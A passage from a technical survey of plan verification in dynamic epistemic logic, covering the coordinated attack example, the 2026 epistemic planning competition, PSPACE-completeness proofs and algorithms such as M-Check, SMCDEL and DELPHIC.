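After n messages, the state therefore has n + 2 worlds. An action with two events can at most double the number of worlds, so the maximum when starting from two worlds is 2 · 2ⁿ. At n = 10, the state has 12 worlds, while the maximum is 2,048. The chain stays short only because delivery has such a restrictive precondition. Dropping unreachable worlds and merging bisimilar ones doesn't shorten it, because every world in the chain is reachable and no two are bisimilar, since they differ in their facts or in how far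 they are from the world where d is false.

Which goals hold depends on the distance to the far end, the world where d is false. That world is n + 1 links away. Each K operator lets the evaluation move along at most one link, so the evaluation of a goal with n nested K operators cannot reach it.

| Messages delivered | Worlds | Ceiling | K_b d | K_a K_b d | K_b K_a K_b d | Common knowledge of d |
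|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 | holds | holds | holds | fails |

In the plan in the row for two messages, a sends word and b sends back a confirmation. This plan works if a needs to know that b has heard. It fails if b must also know that the confirmation arrived, because b cannot tell the actual world from the one where the messenger was lost on the way back. A third message, from a to b, lets b know that the confirmation arrived, but a then doesn't know whether the third message arrived.

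In slides for a 2020 tutorial, Bolander states that n messages achieve exactly n levels of "everybody knows d". The last column never changes because each update preserves the far end of the chain, where d is false.

The order of the messages matters too. If a sends twice in a row, the plan fails at the second step, because the messenger is now with b.

All the passes in the table assume that the messages arrive. A guarantee that also covers losses requires marking both events, delivery and loss. After one message there are then two marked worlds. In the one where the messenger was lost, b still does not know whether d is true, so even the goal K_b d fails. Further messages cannot help, because neither general has a messenger to send. The plan can therefore be correct if messages arrive but guarantee nothing if they may be lost. Only the marking of events in the model shows which case a check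 has tested.

### plank and the 2026 competition

The plank toolkit, which is publicly available and described in the rules of the International Epistemic Planning Competition, can run this kind of check on problems written in EPDDL. Its validator tests whether a proposed plan is correct. The toolkit also translates EPDDL files into a simpler format that other programs can read, and includes a basic planner that tries all shorter plans before longer ones.

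For the competition, a planner writes its plan to a file as a list of action names in square brackets. The two-message plan for the generals could be `[send_ab, send_ba]`. The file doesn't specify who notices each action, so the validator has to take that from the problem description.

An empty list, `[]`, is also a plan. It is valid if the goal already holds, so the validator only has to evaluate the goal in the initial state. A planner that finds no plan writes `null`, which gives the validator nothing to run. `null` can mean either that the planner established that no plan exists or that it failed to find one.

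The validator does not depend on how a planner found its plan, so the competition admitted planners that do not use DEL if they could translate the problems into their own format and return a plan in the required one. Participants could also build on plank's parser, which made entering easier. But if the parser misreads a problem, the planner and the validator could both make the same error, and the validator would then approve a faulty plan.

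The scoring rules ranked planners first by correctness, then by coverage (how many problems a planner can handle), and then by time and memory use. They measured correctness by the number of correct plans, not the proportion. A planner that returned 45 plans, all correct, would beat one that returned 60 plans with 40 correct, even if the second was much faster, but it would lose to one that returned 46 correct plans and 20 wrong ones. Someone who intends to act on a planner's output would care about those 20 errors and would want to validate each plan, whatever the planner's ranking.

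The contest was the first epistemic planning track of the International Planning Competition, which began in 1998. It was part of ICAPS 2026, a planning research conference in Dublin. Entrants submitted source code, and under the rules, the organisers would run it on problems the entrants had not seen, so that nobody could tune a planner to them.

A planner called DEPTH, short for "DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics", came second. Halim Djerroud developed it at UVSQ, a French university. The university's announcement, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, says that DEPTH uses a heuristic search strategy, meaning that it uses estimates to decide which states to explore first. The announcement includes neither the winner's name nor any scores, so readers cannot tell from it how many of DEPTH's plans were correct. The organisers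 planned to release all the planners, problems and related data after the competition, which would let others run the planners again and validate the plans themselves.

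## How hard the check can get

For some plans, building the states one after another takes exponential memory, even if the checker merges bisimilar worlds. A different algorithm can check any plan with polynomial memory, but it may need exponential time. Plan verification is PSPACE-complete, so probably no algorithm is fast on every plan.

Showing that plan verification is PSPACE-complete takes two proofs. The first gives an algorithm that verifies plans using only polynomial memory, which puts the problem in PSPACE. The second translates a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete into plan verification, so a fast method for verifying plans would also solve that other problem quickly.

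### Visiting worlds one at a time

One way to avoid large states is to turn the goal into a question about the initial state. Suppose someone truthfully and publicly announces ψ. Agent a then knows φ if and only if a knew beforehand that φ would hold after any true announcement of ψ. Similar rules exist for other actions, and applying them repeatedly removes every action from the question. But the rules copy preconditions into the formula. Aucher and Schwarzentruber point out in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2013) that the resulting formula can be exponentially long, so this method only moves the growth from the state to the formula.

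Their own algorithm, M-Check, avoids both kinds of growth. After i actions, each world of the current state consists of an initial world followed by i events, such as (w, e, e′) in the two-announcement plan. A single world is therefore short to write down, even if there are exponentially many of them. M-Check stores the world it is looking at in this form and generates others only when a K operator requires them. In outline, it works as follows:

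```
check(world w, events e₁ … eᵢ, formula φ):
    if φ is a fact:     return whether φ is true at w
    if φ is ¬ψ:         return the opposite of check(w, e₁ … eᵢ, ψ)
    if φ is ψ₁ ∧ ψ₂:    return whether both parts pass
    if φ is K_a ψ:
        for each world u to which a has a link from w:
            for each f₁ … fᵢ to which a has links from e₁ … eᵢ:
                if f₁ … fᵢ can occur in turn, starting at u,
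                and check(u, f₁ … fᵢ, ψ) is false:
                    return false
        return true
    if φ is ⟨α⟩ψ:
        if the precondition of α's actual event is false here:
            return false
        return check(w, e₁ … eᵢ and that event, ψ)
```

M-Check tests whether f₁ … fᵢ can occur in turn by calling itself on each precondition. It checks the precondition of f₁ at u, then the precondition of f₂ at u after f₁, and so on.

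In the two-announcement plan, e tells p to a, e′ tells p to b, and nothing happens in f and f′. One part of the goal is ¬K_a K_b p. M-Check evaluates K_a K_b p at the actual world (w, e, e′) like this:

1. Agent a has links from w to w and v, from e to e, and from e′ to f′. The candidates are (w, e, f′) and (v, e, f′).
2. The second candidate drops out because p, the precondition of e, is false at v. M-Check therefore has to evaluate K_b p at (w, e, f′).
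3. Agent b has links from w to w and v, from e to f, and from f′ to f′. The candidates are (w, f, f′) and (v, f, f′), and both can occur.
4. At (v, f, f′), p is false. This makes K_b p false at (w, e, f′) and K_a K_b p false at (w, e, e′), as the goal requires.

At step 4, M-Check needs to store only the actual world and one candidate for each K operator, and it never lists the five worlds of the final state.

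### Polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time

To show that M-Check uses only polynomial memory, Aucher and Schwarzentruber measure the input to each call by adding up the sizes of the initial state, the actions carried out so far and the formula. Each recursive call has a smaller input than the call that made it. Evaluating ψ instead of K_a ψ shortens the formula. Checking the third event's precondition adds a formula, but that formula comes from the description of the third action, which is no longer in the list. The number of unfinished calls therefore never exceeds the size of the original input. Each unfinished call stores little more than one candidate, so the total memory is polynomial.

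M-Check can take a long time because it discards each result after using it and then has to repeat the work. Suppose a plan has ten actions with two events each, agents cannot tell the two events apart, and every combination of events can occur. Starting from a single world, one K operator then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. If the goal is true and has three nested K operators, M-Check evaluates the innermost formula 1,024³ times, which is more than a billion. The procedure that builds the state would be much faster here because it would evaluate each part of the goal only once at each of 1,024 worlds, but it would use more memory to store those worlds.

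M-Check also never needs more than exponential time. It uses a polynomial amount of memory, so it can be in at most exponentially many configurations. It never repeats one, because then it would loop forever, and M-Check always stops with a verdict.

### From quantified formulas to plans

The second proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. These are propositional formulas with "for every truth value of" (∀) or "for some truth value of" (∃) in front for each variable. An example is:

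∀p₁ ∃p₂ (p₁ ↔ p₂)

The formula ∀p₁ ∃p₂ (p₁ ↔ p₂) says that for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ that makes the two equal. It is true, because p₂ can take the same value as p₁. With the quantifiers swapped, ∃p₁ ∀p₂ (p₁ ↔ p₂) is false, because no value of p₁ equals both values of p₂. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula like these is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

In their 2015 paper on complexity, Bolander and colleagues translate each quantified formula into an initial state, a plan and a goal, so that the plan works if and only if the formula is true. For the example, the state and the two actions look like this:

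```
state     w0 → w1 → w2 → w3 → w4 → w5

action 1  b0 → t1 → t2 → t3 → t4 → t5
          │         └──→ c1
          └──→ f1 → f2 → f3 → f4 → f5

action 2  b0 → b1 → t2 → t3 → t4 → t5
               │    └──→ c1 → c2
               └──→ f2 → f3 → f4 → f5
```

The only agent is a, and the arrows are its links. The actual world is w0, and the actual event of each action is b0. There are no facts, and no event has a precondition, so both actions are always applicable and whether the plan works depends only on the goal.

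After both actions, the actual world is (w0, b0, b0). Product update links one world to another for agent a only if a has a link in every position, so each step follows one arrow in all three positions at once. The first step leads from w0 to w1, from b0 to either t1 or f1 in action 1, and from b0 to b1 in action 2, which gives two worlds. At the second step, action 2 can lead to either t2 or f2, so there are four worlds at depth 2, or two links from the actual world. These correspond to the four ways of assigning truth values to p₁ and p₂, with t for true and f for false.

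The goal has to identify these values from the links alone, because formulas cannot name events. The side chains of c events make this possible. If action 1 is at t2, its next step can lead to c1, which has no outgoing links, so any world with c1 in that position is a dead end, whatever is in the other positions. Action 2's side chain has two events, so if action 2 is at t2, there is a dead end exactly two steps away. Paths that avoid the side chains end after three steps, at w5.

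| World at depth 2 | Dead end after one step (p₁)? | Dead end after two steps (p₂)? | Is p₁ ↔ p₂ true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w2, t2, t2) | yes | yes | yes |
| (w2, t2, f2) | yes | no | no |
| (w2, f2, t2) | no | yes | no |
| (w2, f2, f2) | no | no | yes |

To write the goal, let ⊥ stand for a contradiction and let M_a φ abbreviate ¬K_a ¬φ, "a considers φ possible". K_a ⊥ is true only at a dead end, where a considers no world possible. The translation replaces p₁ with M_a K_a ⊥ and p₂ with M_a M_a K_a ⊥. It replaces ∀ with K_a, which requires something of every world that a considers possible, and ∃ with M_a, which requires it of at least one. The complete goal is:

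K_a M_a (M_a K_a ⊥ ↔ M_a M_a K_a ⊥)

At the depth-1 world where p₁ is true, a considers the first two rows of the table possible, and p₁ ↔ p₂ holds in the first. At the depth-1 world where p₁ is false, a considers the last two rows possible, and p₁ ↔ p₂ holds in the last. M_a (p₁ ↔ p₂) is therefore true at both worlds at depth 1, so the goal is true at the actual world and the plan works.

If the goal begins with M_a K_a instead, it corresponds to ∃p₁ ∀p₂ (p₁ ↔ p₂). With the same state and actions, the plan now fails because each world at depth 1 links to a row where p₁ ↔ p₂ is false.

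A formula with n variables becomes a plan with n actions. The initial state has 2n + 2 worlds, each action has 4n + 4 events, and the goal is at most about n times as long as the formula. The translation therefore takes polynomial time. Each action doubles the number of branches, so the final state has 2ⁿ worlds at depth n. Merging worlds cannot reduce this number, because any two of these worlds differ in the value of some variable, and the goal language can express that difference.

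With 20 variables, the input has 42 worlds and 20 actions of 84 events each, but the final state has 1,048,576 different worlds at depth 20. M-Check can evaluate the goal while storing fewer than 900 names of worlds and events, because at most 41 K operators are nested and each adds one world and 20 events. But if all 20 quantifiers are ∀ and the formula is true, it has to visit all 1,048,576 worlds.

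### What the proof relies on

The construction uses actions with many events and a goal of modal depth 2n + 1, where n is the number of variables. The 20-variable goal therefore has depth 41, while the goals of the parcel and two-announcement plans have depths 1 and 2.

The proof uses no actions that change facts, no preconditions that mention knowledge, and no second agent. Hard cases can therefore remain after a modeller removes all three of these features, even though they might seem to be what makes epistemic plans difficult.

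The construction needs unusual links. Agent a has links from w0 to w1 and from w1 to w2, but none from w0 to itself or to w2. At worlds with no outgoing links, agent a has contradictory beliefs. The construction violates all four of the axioms T, D, 4 and 5, but hardness does not depend on such an unrealistic agent. De Haan and van de Pol (2018) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that two agents with ordinary S5 knowledge are enough to make the problem hard.

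Aucher and Schwarzentruber had already proved in 2013 that model checking is PSPACE-hard, but their proof did not cover plan verification. It used an operator for nondeterministic choice, written ∪. The formula [α ∪ β]φ requires φ to hold after both α and β, each taken separately, while ⟨α ∪ β⟩φ requires it to hold after at least one of them. In their translation, carrying out the i-th action makes the i-th variable true, and an action that does nothing leaves it false. The example formula is then true if, whichever action in the first pair happens, at least one action in the second pair makes p₁ ↔ p₂ true.

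A plan is a fixed sequence, so it contains no such choices. Each fixed sequence in the 2013 construction is easy to check, because with n variables the state never has more than n + 2 worlds after merging. All the difficulty comes from the number of possible sequences, which is 2ⁿ. Aucher and Schwarzentruber left open whether model checking is still hard without ∪. The 2015 proof shows that it is, by moving the choices from the actions into the links. A single state then contains both values of each variable, and the K operators in the goal range over them. Bolander and colleagues note that van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik independently proved a similar result the same year.

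### Common knowledge and compact descriptions

The published version of M-Check assumes that actions do not change facts and that formulas do not involve common knowledge. In *Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Common Knowledge*, Charrier and Schwarzentruber remove both restrictions and show that model checking is still PSPACE-complete.

When events can change facts, the algorithm needs one more kind of call. To find out whether p is true after the last event, it evaluates that event's postcondition for p in the world just before the event.

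Common knowledge is harder to check. To test whether φ is common knowledge, the algorithm has to find every world it can reach by following any number of links. The shortest route to a world may pass through exponentially many others, which is too many to store. Charrier and Schwarzentruber solve this by repeatedly cutting the route in half. To test whether a route of at most 1,024 steps leads from x to y, the algorithm tries each world z as a midpoint. It tests whether 512 steps are enough to get from x to z, then reuses the same memory to test whether 512 are enough to get from z to y. After ten halvings, only single steps remain, so the algorithm never has to remember more than ten midpoints at once. In a state with 2ⁿ worlds, it has to remember about n midpoints at once.

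The input can also describe the worlds without listing them. In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on them but not whether she does herself. With 30 children, a list of the possible worlds has 2³⁰ entries, more than a billion. A compact description consists of 30 facts, one for each child, and a rule that each child considers possible any world that matches the present one except perhaps in whether she herself is muddy. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete for such input. An algorithm like M-Check can generate the worlds one at a time, and each takes only 30 bits to store.

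Compact input does make one problem harder, namely evaluating a formula in a state. This takes polynomial time when the state is listed, but Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, prove that it is PSPACE-complete for a common type of compact description, even without actions. Their proof also uses quantified formulas but is much shorter. For the example above, agent 1 sees every fact except p₁, and agent 2 sees every fact except p₂. The formula K₁ ¬K₂ ¬(p₁ ↔ p₂) then means the same as ∀p₁ ∃p₂ (p₁ ↔ p₂), because agent 1 considers both values of p₁ possible and agent 2 considers both values of p₂ possible. These agents have ordinary S5 knowledge. With n variables there are 2ⁿ worlds, but the description lists only the n facts and what each agent sees.

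Compact descriptions can still be a reasonable choice, because an algorithm that is polynomial in the length of a billion-entry list is no help if the list is too large to store. Behnke and colleagues recommend writing the problem in compact form from the start and never converting it to or from a list.

The same trade-off between time and memory appears here. This version of M-Check uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The method that works well in practice stores formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no tests on one fact at a time. These diagrams can grow exponentially. For one announcement whose length is proportional to n, the diagram needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes.

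All of these results assume that the reviewer knows the starting state. A reviewer with a short list of possible starting states can combine them into one state with several marked worlds, as described earlier. If the reviewer has only a condition, such as "the daughter does not yet know", the plan has to work from every state that satisfies it, and there may be infinitely many. Charrier and Schwarzentruber treat this as a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether any state makes a given formula true. The reviewer tests the plan by checking whether some state satisfies the starting condition but makes the plan fail.

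If the language includes common knowledge, satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow like 2 to the power of an exponential. Some of these problems also provably need more than polynomial memory. A reviewer who can determine the exact starting state therefore has a much easier problem.

### Whether the check has to be slow

Because verification is PSPACE-complete, an algorithm that verified every plan in polynomial time would give every problem in PSPACE a polynomial-time algorithm, and P would equal PSPACE. Almost nobody expects this, but as of early December 2026 nobody has ruled it out, so PSPACE-completeness does not by itself prove that verification is slow.

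A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, because PSPACE contains NP, but no one has proved either. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved. Fortnow is confident that the classes differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

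A proof that P differs from PSPACE would rule out verification in polynomial time, but it would not show that verification takes exponential time, because many rates of growth lie between the two. The exponential time hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about propositional formulas, requires exponential time in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than any exponential. The result concerns a problem in NP and provides no faster way to verify plans, but it shows that "probably not polynomial" does not imply "exponential", even for problems where researchers had long assumed both.

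### What this means for a particular plan

A worst-case result describes the hardest inputs of each size. Assuming that P differs from PSPACE, every correct plan checker takes more than polynomial time on some inputs. A check that runs out of time or memory has produced no verdict, so the reviewer should not count it as evidence that the plan fails. Someone can also write hard inputs deliberately using the translation above, and every step in the resulting plans passes its applicability test.

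A classical plan needs no separate proof that it works, because checking it takes only polynomial time. The result also suggests that a planner can't always attach a short certificate that makes an epistemic plan quick to check. If every working plan had such a certificate, plan verification would be in NP, and NP would equal PSPACE. Researchers consider this very unlikely too, although no one has disproved it.

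An exchange of questions and answers can do more than a written certificate. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) refers to the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time checker by answering a series of partly random questions. The checker catches a lying prover with high probability. In principle, a reviewer with little computing power could confirm that a plan works without trusting the planner. But the planner would have to do the heavy computation itself, and a small chance of error would remain.

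The theorem does not predict how long it will take to check any particular plan. After proving their hardness result, Aucher and Schwarzentruber remark that DEMO, an early DEL model checker, was often faster than other model checkers on the same problems. Conversely, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly may be no faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm for propositional formulas still tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

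A reviewer can make a first estimate of how many worlds a plan could produce by multiplying the number of initial worlds by the number of events in each action. Two initial worlds and five actions with two events each give at most 64 worlds, which any computer can handle. With 30 such actions, the maximum is over two billion, although the real number can be far smaller, as it is for the generals' messages.

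## Which plans are cheap to check, and how tools cut the cost

A reviewer can often tell in advance whether a plan will take little computation to check, because the amount depends largely on how each action's events are linked. Some actions can double the number of worlds each time they occur, while others can never add any.

### Actions that keep the state small

A public announcement has only one event, so it can delete worlds but not add them. The checker therefore evaluates each announcement in a state no larger than the initial one. This takes polynomial time, even if the announcement is about knowledge. If the numbers in Anne and Bill's puzzle go up to 1,000, the initial state has 1,000 worlds, and no series of announcements can produce more.

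Some actions with several events also take little computation to check. In their 2015 paper on complexity, Bolander and colleagues call an action a chain if its events form a single line, where each event links only to the next and the last may link to itself. For example, if the post office moves the parcel to another branch overnight and tells nobody, the actual event is the move. Every agent's only link from it leads to "nothing happens", which links only to itself.

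In a chain, each event leads to at most one other event. After following k links from the actual world, a checker must therefore be at the k-th event after the actual one for every action in the plan, or at the last event if that action's chain is shorter. Two reachable worlds can differ only in the initial world they came from and the number of links followed, and that number stops mattering after the end of the longest chain. This limits the number of reachable worlds enough to make the whole check polynomial. With 10 initial worlds and chains of at most three events, for example, there are at most 30 reachable worlds, however many actions the plan has.

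Bolander and colleagues state the stronger bound that a chain never increases the number of reachable worlds. This is true if all routes from the actual world to any given world have the same length, but it can fail when there are loops. For example, a single world with a link to itself becomes two worlds after the two-event chain above. The check takes polynomial time either way.

The argument fails once an event has links to two different events. In a private announcement to agent a, a's link from the announcement leads back to the announcement, while b's leads to "nothing happens". Each further action of this kind can add its own choice at every step, and the choices multiply. The plans in the hardness proof above use only trees, which are actions whose events branch but never rejoin, so branching alone is enough to make verification PSPACE-hard.

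### One agent or several

When agents have S5 knowledge, an agent's links run in both directions, so most actions are not chains. De Haan and van de Pol worked out how hard model checking is in this setting.

| Agents | Marked worlds and events | Can actions change facts? | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One of each | No | Polynomial time |
| One | One of each | Yes | Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
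| One | Possibly several | Either | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | Either | Either | PSPACE-complete |

The first case is easy because a single S5 agent considers the same worlds possible from every world in its group. Two worlds in the group with the same facts are therefore interchangeable, and the checker can merge them. If actions don't change facts, every new world has the same facts as some old one, so the merged group never grows.

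Actions that change facts remove this limit. If someone tosses 20 coins out of the agent's sight, one world becomes 1,048,576, and no two of them have the same facts. The class Δ₂ᵖ, which includes NP, contains the problems that an algorithm could solve in polynomial time if it could test in a single step whether any propositional formula is satisfiable. In the proof of Δ₂ᵖ-hardness, the plan's first actions create a world for every assignment of truth values to a formula's variables. Each later action in effect runs a satisfiability test and fixes one variable in all these worlds. The variable becomes true if some remaining assignment that makes it true satisfies the formula, and false otherwise.

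The third row makes checking a plan look harder than it is. Its proof alternates between "for every marked event" and "for some marked event", but a plan has to work for every marked event, so one failing run of events is enough to refute it. If facts don't change, the method for the first row can confirm in polynomial time that a given run fails. Checking a plan under that condition is therefore no harder than showing that a propositional formula is unsatisfiable, which is probably easier than a PSPACE-complete problem.

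The fourth row does apply to plans, because De Haan and van de Pol prove hardness for a fixed sequence of actions, each with one marked event, using two agents and only three facts. The actions can all be semi-private announcements, like the letter that one agent reads while the other watches, although what the reader learns may be about knowledge.

### Which quantities have to be small

*Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) examines whether a plan is easy to check if it involves few agents, or if its goal has little nesting. It analyses how running time depends on such quantities as well as on input size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) × p(n), where n is the size of the input, p is a polynomial and f is any computable function. Any faster-than-polynomial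 growth in running time then depends only on k. For example, a formula with 10 variables has 1,024 possible assignments however long it is, so satisfiability is tractable when the number of variables is small.

They considered seven quantities:

- the number of agents
- the number of facts
- the number of actions in the plan
- the largest number of events in an action
- the length of the longest precondition
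- the length of the goal
- the modal depth of the goal

There are 128 ways to choose which of these are small. Van de Pol and colleagues settled most of them, and Bolander and Lequen (2022), in *Parameterized Complexity of Dynamic Belief Updates*, settled the last 14. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the check is tractable only if the small quantities include at least one of these two sets:

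- the number of actions and the number of events per action
- the number of actions, agents and facts, and the lengths of the preconditions and the goal

For the first set, building each state directly is enough, because u actions with at most e events each multiply the number of worlds by at most eᵘ.

The number of actions appears in both sets, so a long plan can be hard to check even if the other six quantities are small. A short plan can also be hard to check if its actions have many events and there are many agents or facts.

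Modal depth, the number of levels of nesting in a formula, is in neither set. In *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018) compare this with a common view in cognitive science that reasoning about other people's beliefs is hard because the beliefs are nested. Several of the experiments they cite found that people's performance drops markedly at the fourth level of nesting. Yet checking a plan is NP-hard even for goals of depth 1, because one K operator can range over exponentially many worlds. They add that people may still find nesting hard for another reason, such as limited working memory.

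Depth does matter in the algorithm that Bolander and Lequen use for the second set. If the merging procedure described earlier stops after k rounds of splitting, the worlds in each group agree on every formula of depth up to k. When all preconditions are propositional, the checker can run the procedure after every action and stop each time after o rounds, where o is the depth of the goal. Preconditions about knowledge require more rounds, but o + uc rounds are always enough for a plan of u actions whose preconditions have length at most c.

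In the generals example, the chain has 1,002 worlds after 1,000 deliveries, and exact merging cannot shorten it. But if the goal has depth 2, only the three worlds at each end need to stay separate. The rest merge into one, leaving seven worlds, and further messages don't add any.

The general guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. For two agents and two facts, Bolander and Lequen prove a bound of 4 worlds after no rounds of splitting, 1,024 after one round, and 2²⁰⁵⁸ after two. "Tractable" here means that the bound does not depend on the rest of the input, though it can still be enormous.

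They also discuss fixing the number of rounds in advance, regardless of how many the plan requires. This is tractable when there are few agents and facts, but it can give the wrong result if the plan depends on deeper reasoning than the limit allows. They see this as some evidence that depth makes such reasoning hard after all, and leave a full investigation to future work.

### Reordering and repeating actions

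When every precondition is propositional and no action changes a fact, either of two shortcuts can turn a long plan into a short one before the check begins.

The first is that the order of the actions does not affect the final state, as Löwe and colleagues showed. After events e and e′, the world (w, e, e′) exists if and only if w satisfies the preconditions of both events, and its links depend on w, e and e′ separately. Reversing the order of the actions produces the same worlds and links, with each world (w, e, e′) renamed (w, e′, e).

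For example, the plan in which agent b watches agent a read the letter and is then privately told p fails because b works out that a knows p. Telling b first doesn't fix the plan, because b then knows p when a opens the letter and still concludes that a knows it. No reordering can help, so the planner has to change one of the actions.

Order matters again if either assumption fails. Anne and Bill's announcements are about knowledge, and their plan fails if Bill speaks first. The father's trip to the post office changes facts, and he cannot collect the present before he gets there. Even when both assumptions hold, order can affect whether the plan meets conditions that apply partway through, such as keeping a party secret until the day.

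The second shortcut is that repeating an action eventually stops having any effect. A public announcement or a chain has no further effect after the first time. Bolander and colleagues prove that a tree with l leaves, or final events, has no further effect after l repetitions.

A second repetition can make a difference if b sees a receive a message without knowing whether it says p or q. The message actually says p. The following tree describes the action, with a link from each leaf to itself for both agents:

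```
e  (a hears p)
├── a, b ──→ f₁  (a hears p)
└── b ─────→ f₂  (a hears q)
```

Suppose p and q are both true, and neither agent initially knows anything about either. After one message, b considers it possible that a knows p and possible that a knows q, but not that a knows both. After two messages, b also considers it possible that one message conveyed p and the other q, in which case a knows both. A third message adds no new possibility, because a learns the same information from any mixture of the two messages. The tree has two leaves, so this matches the bound.

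With these shortcuts combined, the checker only has to count how often each action occurs, up to that action's limit. A plan of 1,000 steps that uses only five different trees with two leaves each is equivalent to a plan of at most ten steps. The shortcuts don't help with the hard plans of the previous section, because each action in those plans occurs only once.

Many ordinary actions, such as private announcements, are not trees, because an event other than a leaf has a link to itself. A program can unfold such an action into a tree that gives the same results for goals up to a chosen depth. Bolander and colleagues also give a limit, which doesn't require unfolding, on how many times applying an action can make a difference. For a goal of depth n, the limit is the number of different paths of n links that start at the actual event, including shorter paths that reach a dead end. For a private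 announcement and a goal of depth 2, this limit is three, while an earlier one by Sadzik is four. Both are higher than necessary, since repeating a private announcement never has any effect.

### Replacing lists of worlds with formulas

If a plan has no helpful structure, a tool can still save work by storing the state compactly, as described above. SMCDEL, a model checker for DEL, does this by storing the vocabulary of facts, a formula called the state law that is true in exactly the possible worlds, and, in the S5 version, the facts each agent can observe. An agent considers a world possible if that world satisfies the state law and matches the present world on every fact the agent observes. SMCDEL stores the law as a binary decision diagram.

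It evaluates K_a φ by translating it into a formula without K operators. The translation requires that, for every combination of values of the facts that agent a cannot observe, φ is true whenever the state law is true.

Take the muddy children puzzle with three children, and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ stand for "child 1 is muddy" and so on. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, so the law is m₁ ∨ m₂ ∨ m₃, where ∨ means "or". Child 1 can observe only m₂ and m₃. To translate "child 1 knows that she is muddy", SMCDEL considers both values of m₁:

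1. If m₁ is true, then she is muddy, so the requirement is met.
2. If m₁ is false, then she is not muddy, so the requirement is met only if the law is false. This happens when m₂ and m₃ are both false.

The translation is therefore ¬m₂ ∧ ¬m₃, so she knows she is muddy exactly when she sees no mud on the others. With 30 children, the translation is a conjunction of 29 negated facts. When someone makes another public announcement, SMCDEL translates it the same way and adds the result to the law.

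Behnke and colleagues report that this method outperforms ordinary lists of worlds in benchmarks. However, plans made only of public announcements are no longer guaranteed to be quick to check, because model checking on such compact input is PSPACE-complete even without actions.

Their 2025 comparison also covers mental programs, another compact format. A mental program describes how to change the facts of one world to get the worlds that an agent considers possible from it. Behnke and colleagues give an example with two agents in which a decision diagram suits one agent's links and a mental program suits the other's, so neither format is a safe default. Switching between them is also risky, because their translations in both directions can produce exponentially large output. They prove that no small translation from programs to diagrams exists, and conjecture the same for the other direction.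 With one exception, nobody had implemented the models based on mental programs, so the comparison covers theoretical complexity, not running times.

### Reusing what has not changed

Product update copies worlds even when an agent has learned nothing. *DELPHIC* (Burigana, Felli and Montali, 2023) illustrates this with a coin in a box. Neither of two agents, *a* and *b*, knows whether the coin shows heads or tails. It shows heads, and *a* looks into the box while *b* is distracted. The new state has three worlds, two of which are exact copies of the original two, created only to represent what *b* still believes.

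DELPHIC avoids the copying by replacing worlds with possibilities. A possibility specifies which facts are true and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that agent considers open. A possibility can belong to one of its own sets. After agent a looks into the box, DELPHIC needs only one new possibility. In it, the coin shows heads, agent a considers only this new possibility open, and agent b considers only the two old ones open.

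This representation also makes a separate merging step unnecessary, because bisimilar states correspond to the same possibilities. Burigana and colleagues implemented both approaches in answer set programming, a language whose programs consist of logical rules, and found that DELPHIC used less time and memory.

Burigana and colleagues prove that their framework is equivalent to standard DEL, so changing the representation, unlike limiting depth, doesn't affect the result of any check. But it offers no better guarantee in the worst case. If every action changes what every agent believes, there may be nothing to reuse, and both methods then produce states with the same structure.

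### Translating beliefs into classical facts

The most drastic way to reduce the computation is to return to a list of facts. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2021) treats each nested belief as a separate fact, so "a believes that b believes p" becomes one entry in the list. The modeller sets a maximum nesting depth to keep the list finite. Any classical planner that supports negative preconditions and conditional effects can then search for a plan, and the paper's tool can also simulate a given plan.

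Each of these facts needs rules for when an action changes it, and Muise and colleagues generate most of these rules automatically. The modeller describes an action's direct effects and the condition under which each agent notices it. For example, if a enters a room and b notices, the program adds an effect that makes b believe a is there. Other rules keep beliefs consistent, so that an agent who comes to believe p stops believing ¬p.

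They compared their tool with EFP 2.0 on a problem called Grapevine. EFP 2.0 is a planner that works with worlds and links. In Grapevine, four agents move between rooms and share secrets, sometimes falsely, and the goal consists of several conditions on who believes what. The table gives the total time in seconds to find a plan, with a limit of one hour. For the last column, they removed irrelevant facts by hand before running EFP 2.0.

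| Conditions in the goal | Maximum depth | Muise and colleagues | EFP 2.0 | EFP 2.0, simplified problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.46 | 39.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.47 | 2,698.30 | 100.22 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.46 | over an hour | no result |
| 2 | 2 | 9.28 | 48.43 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 | 9.26 | 3,413.02 | 14.37 |
| 8 | 2 | 9.76 | over an hour | no result |

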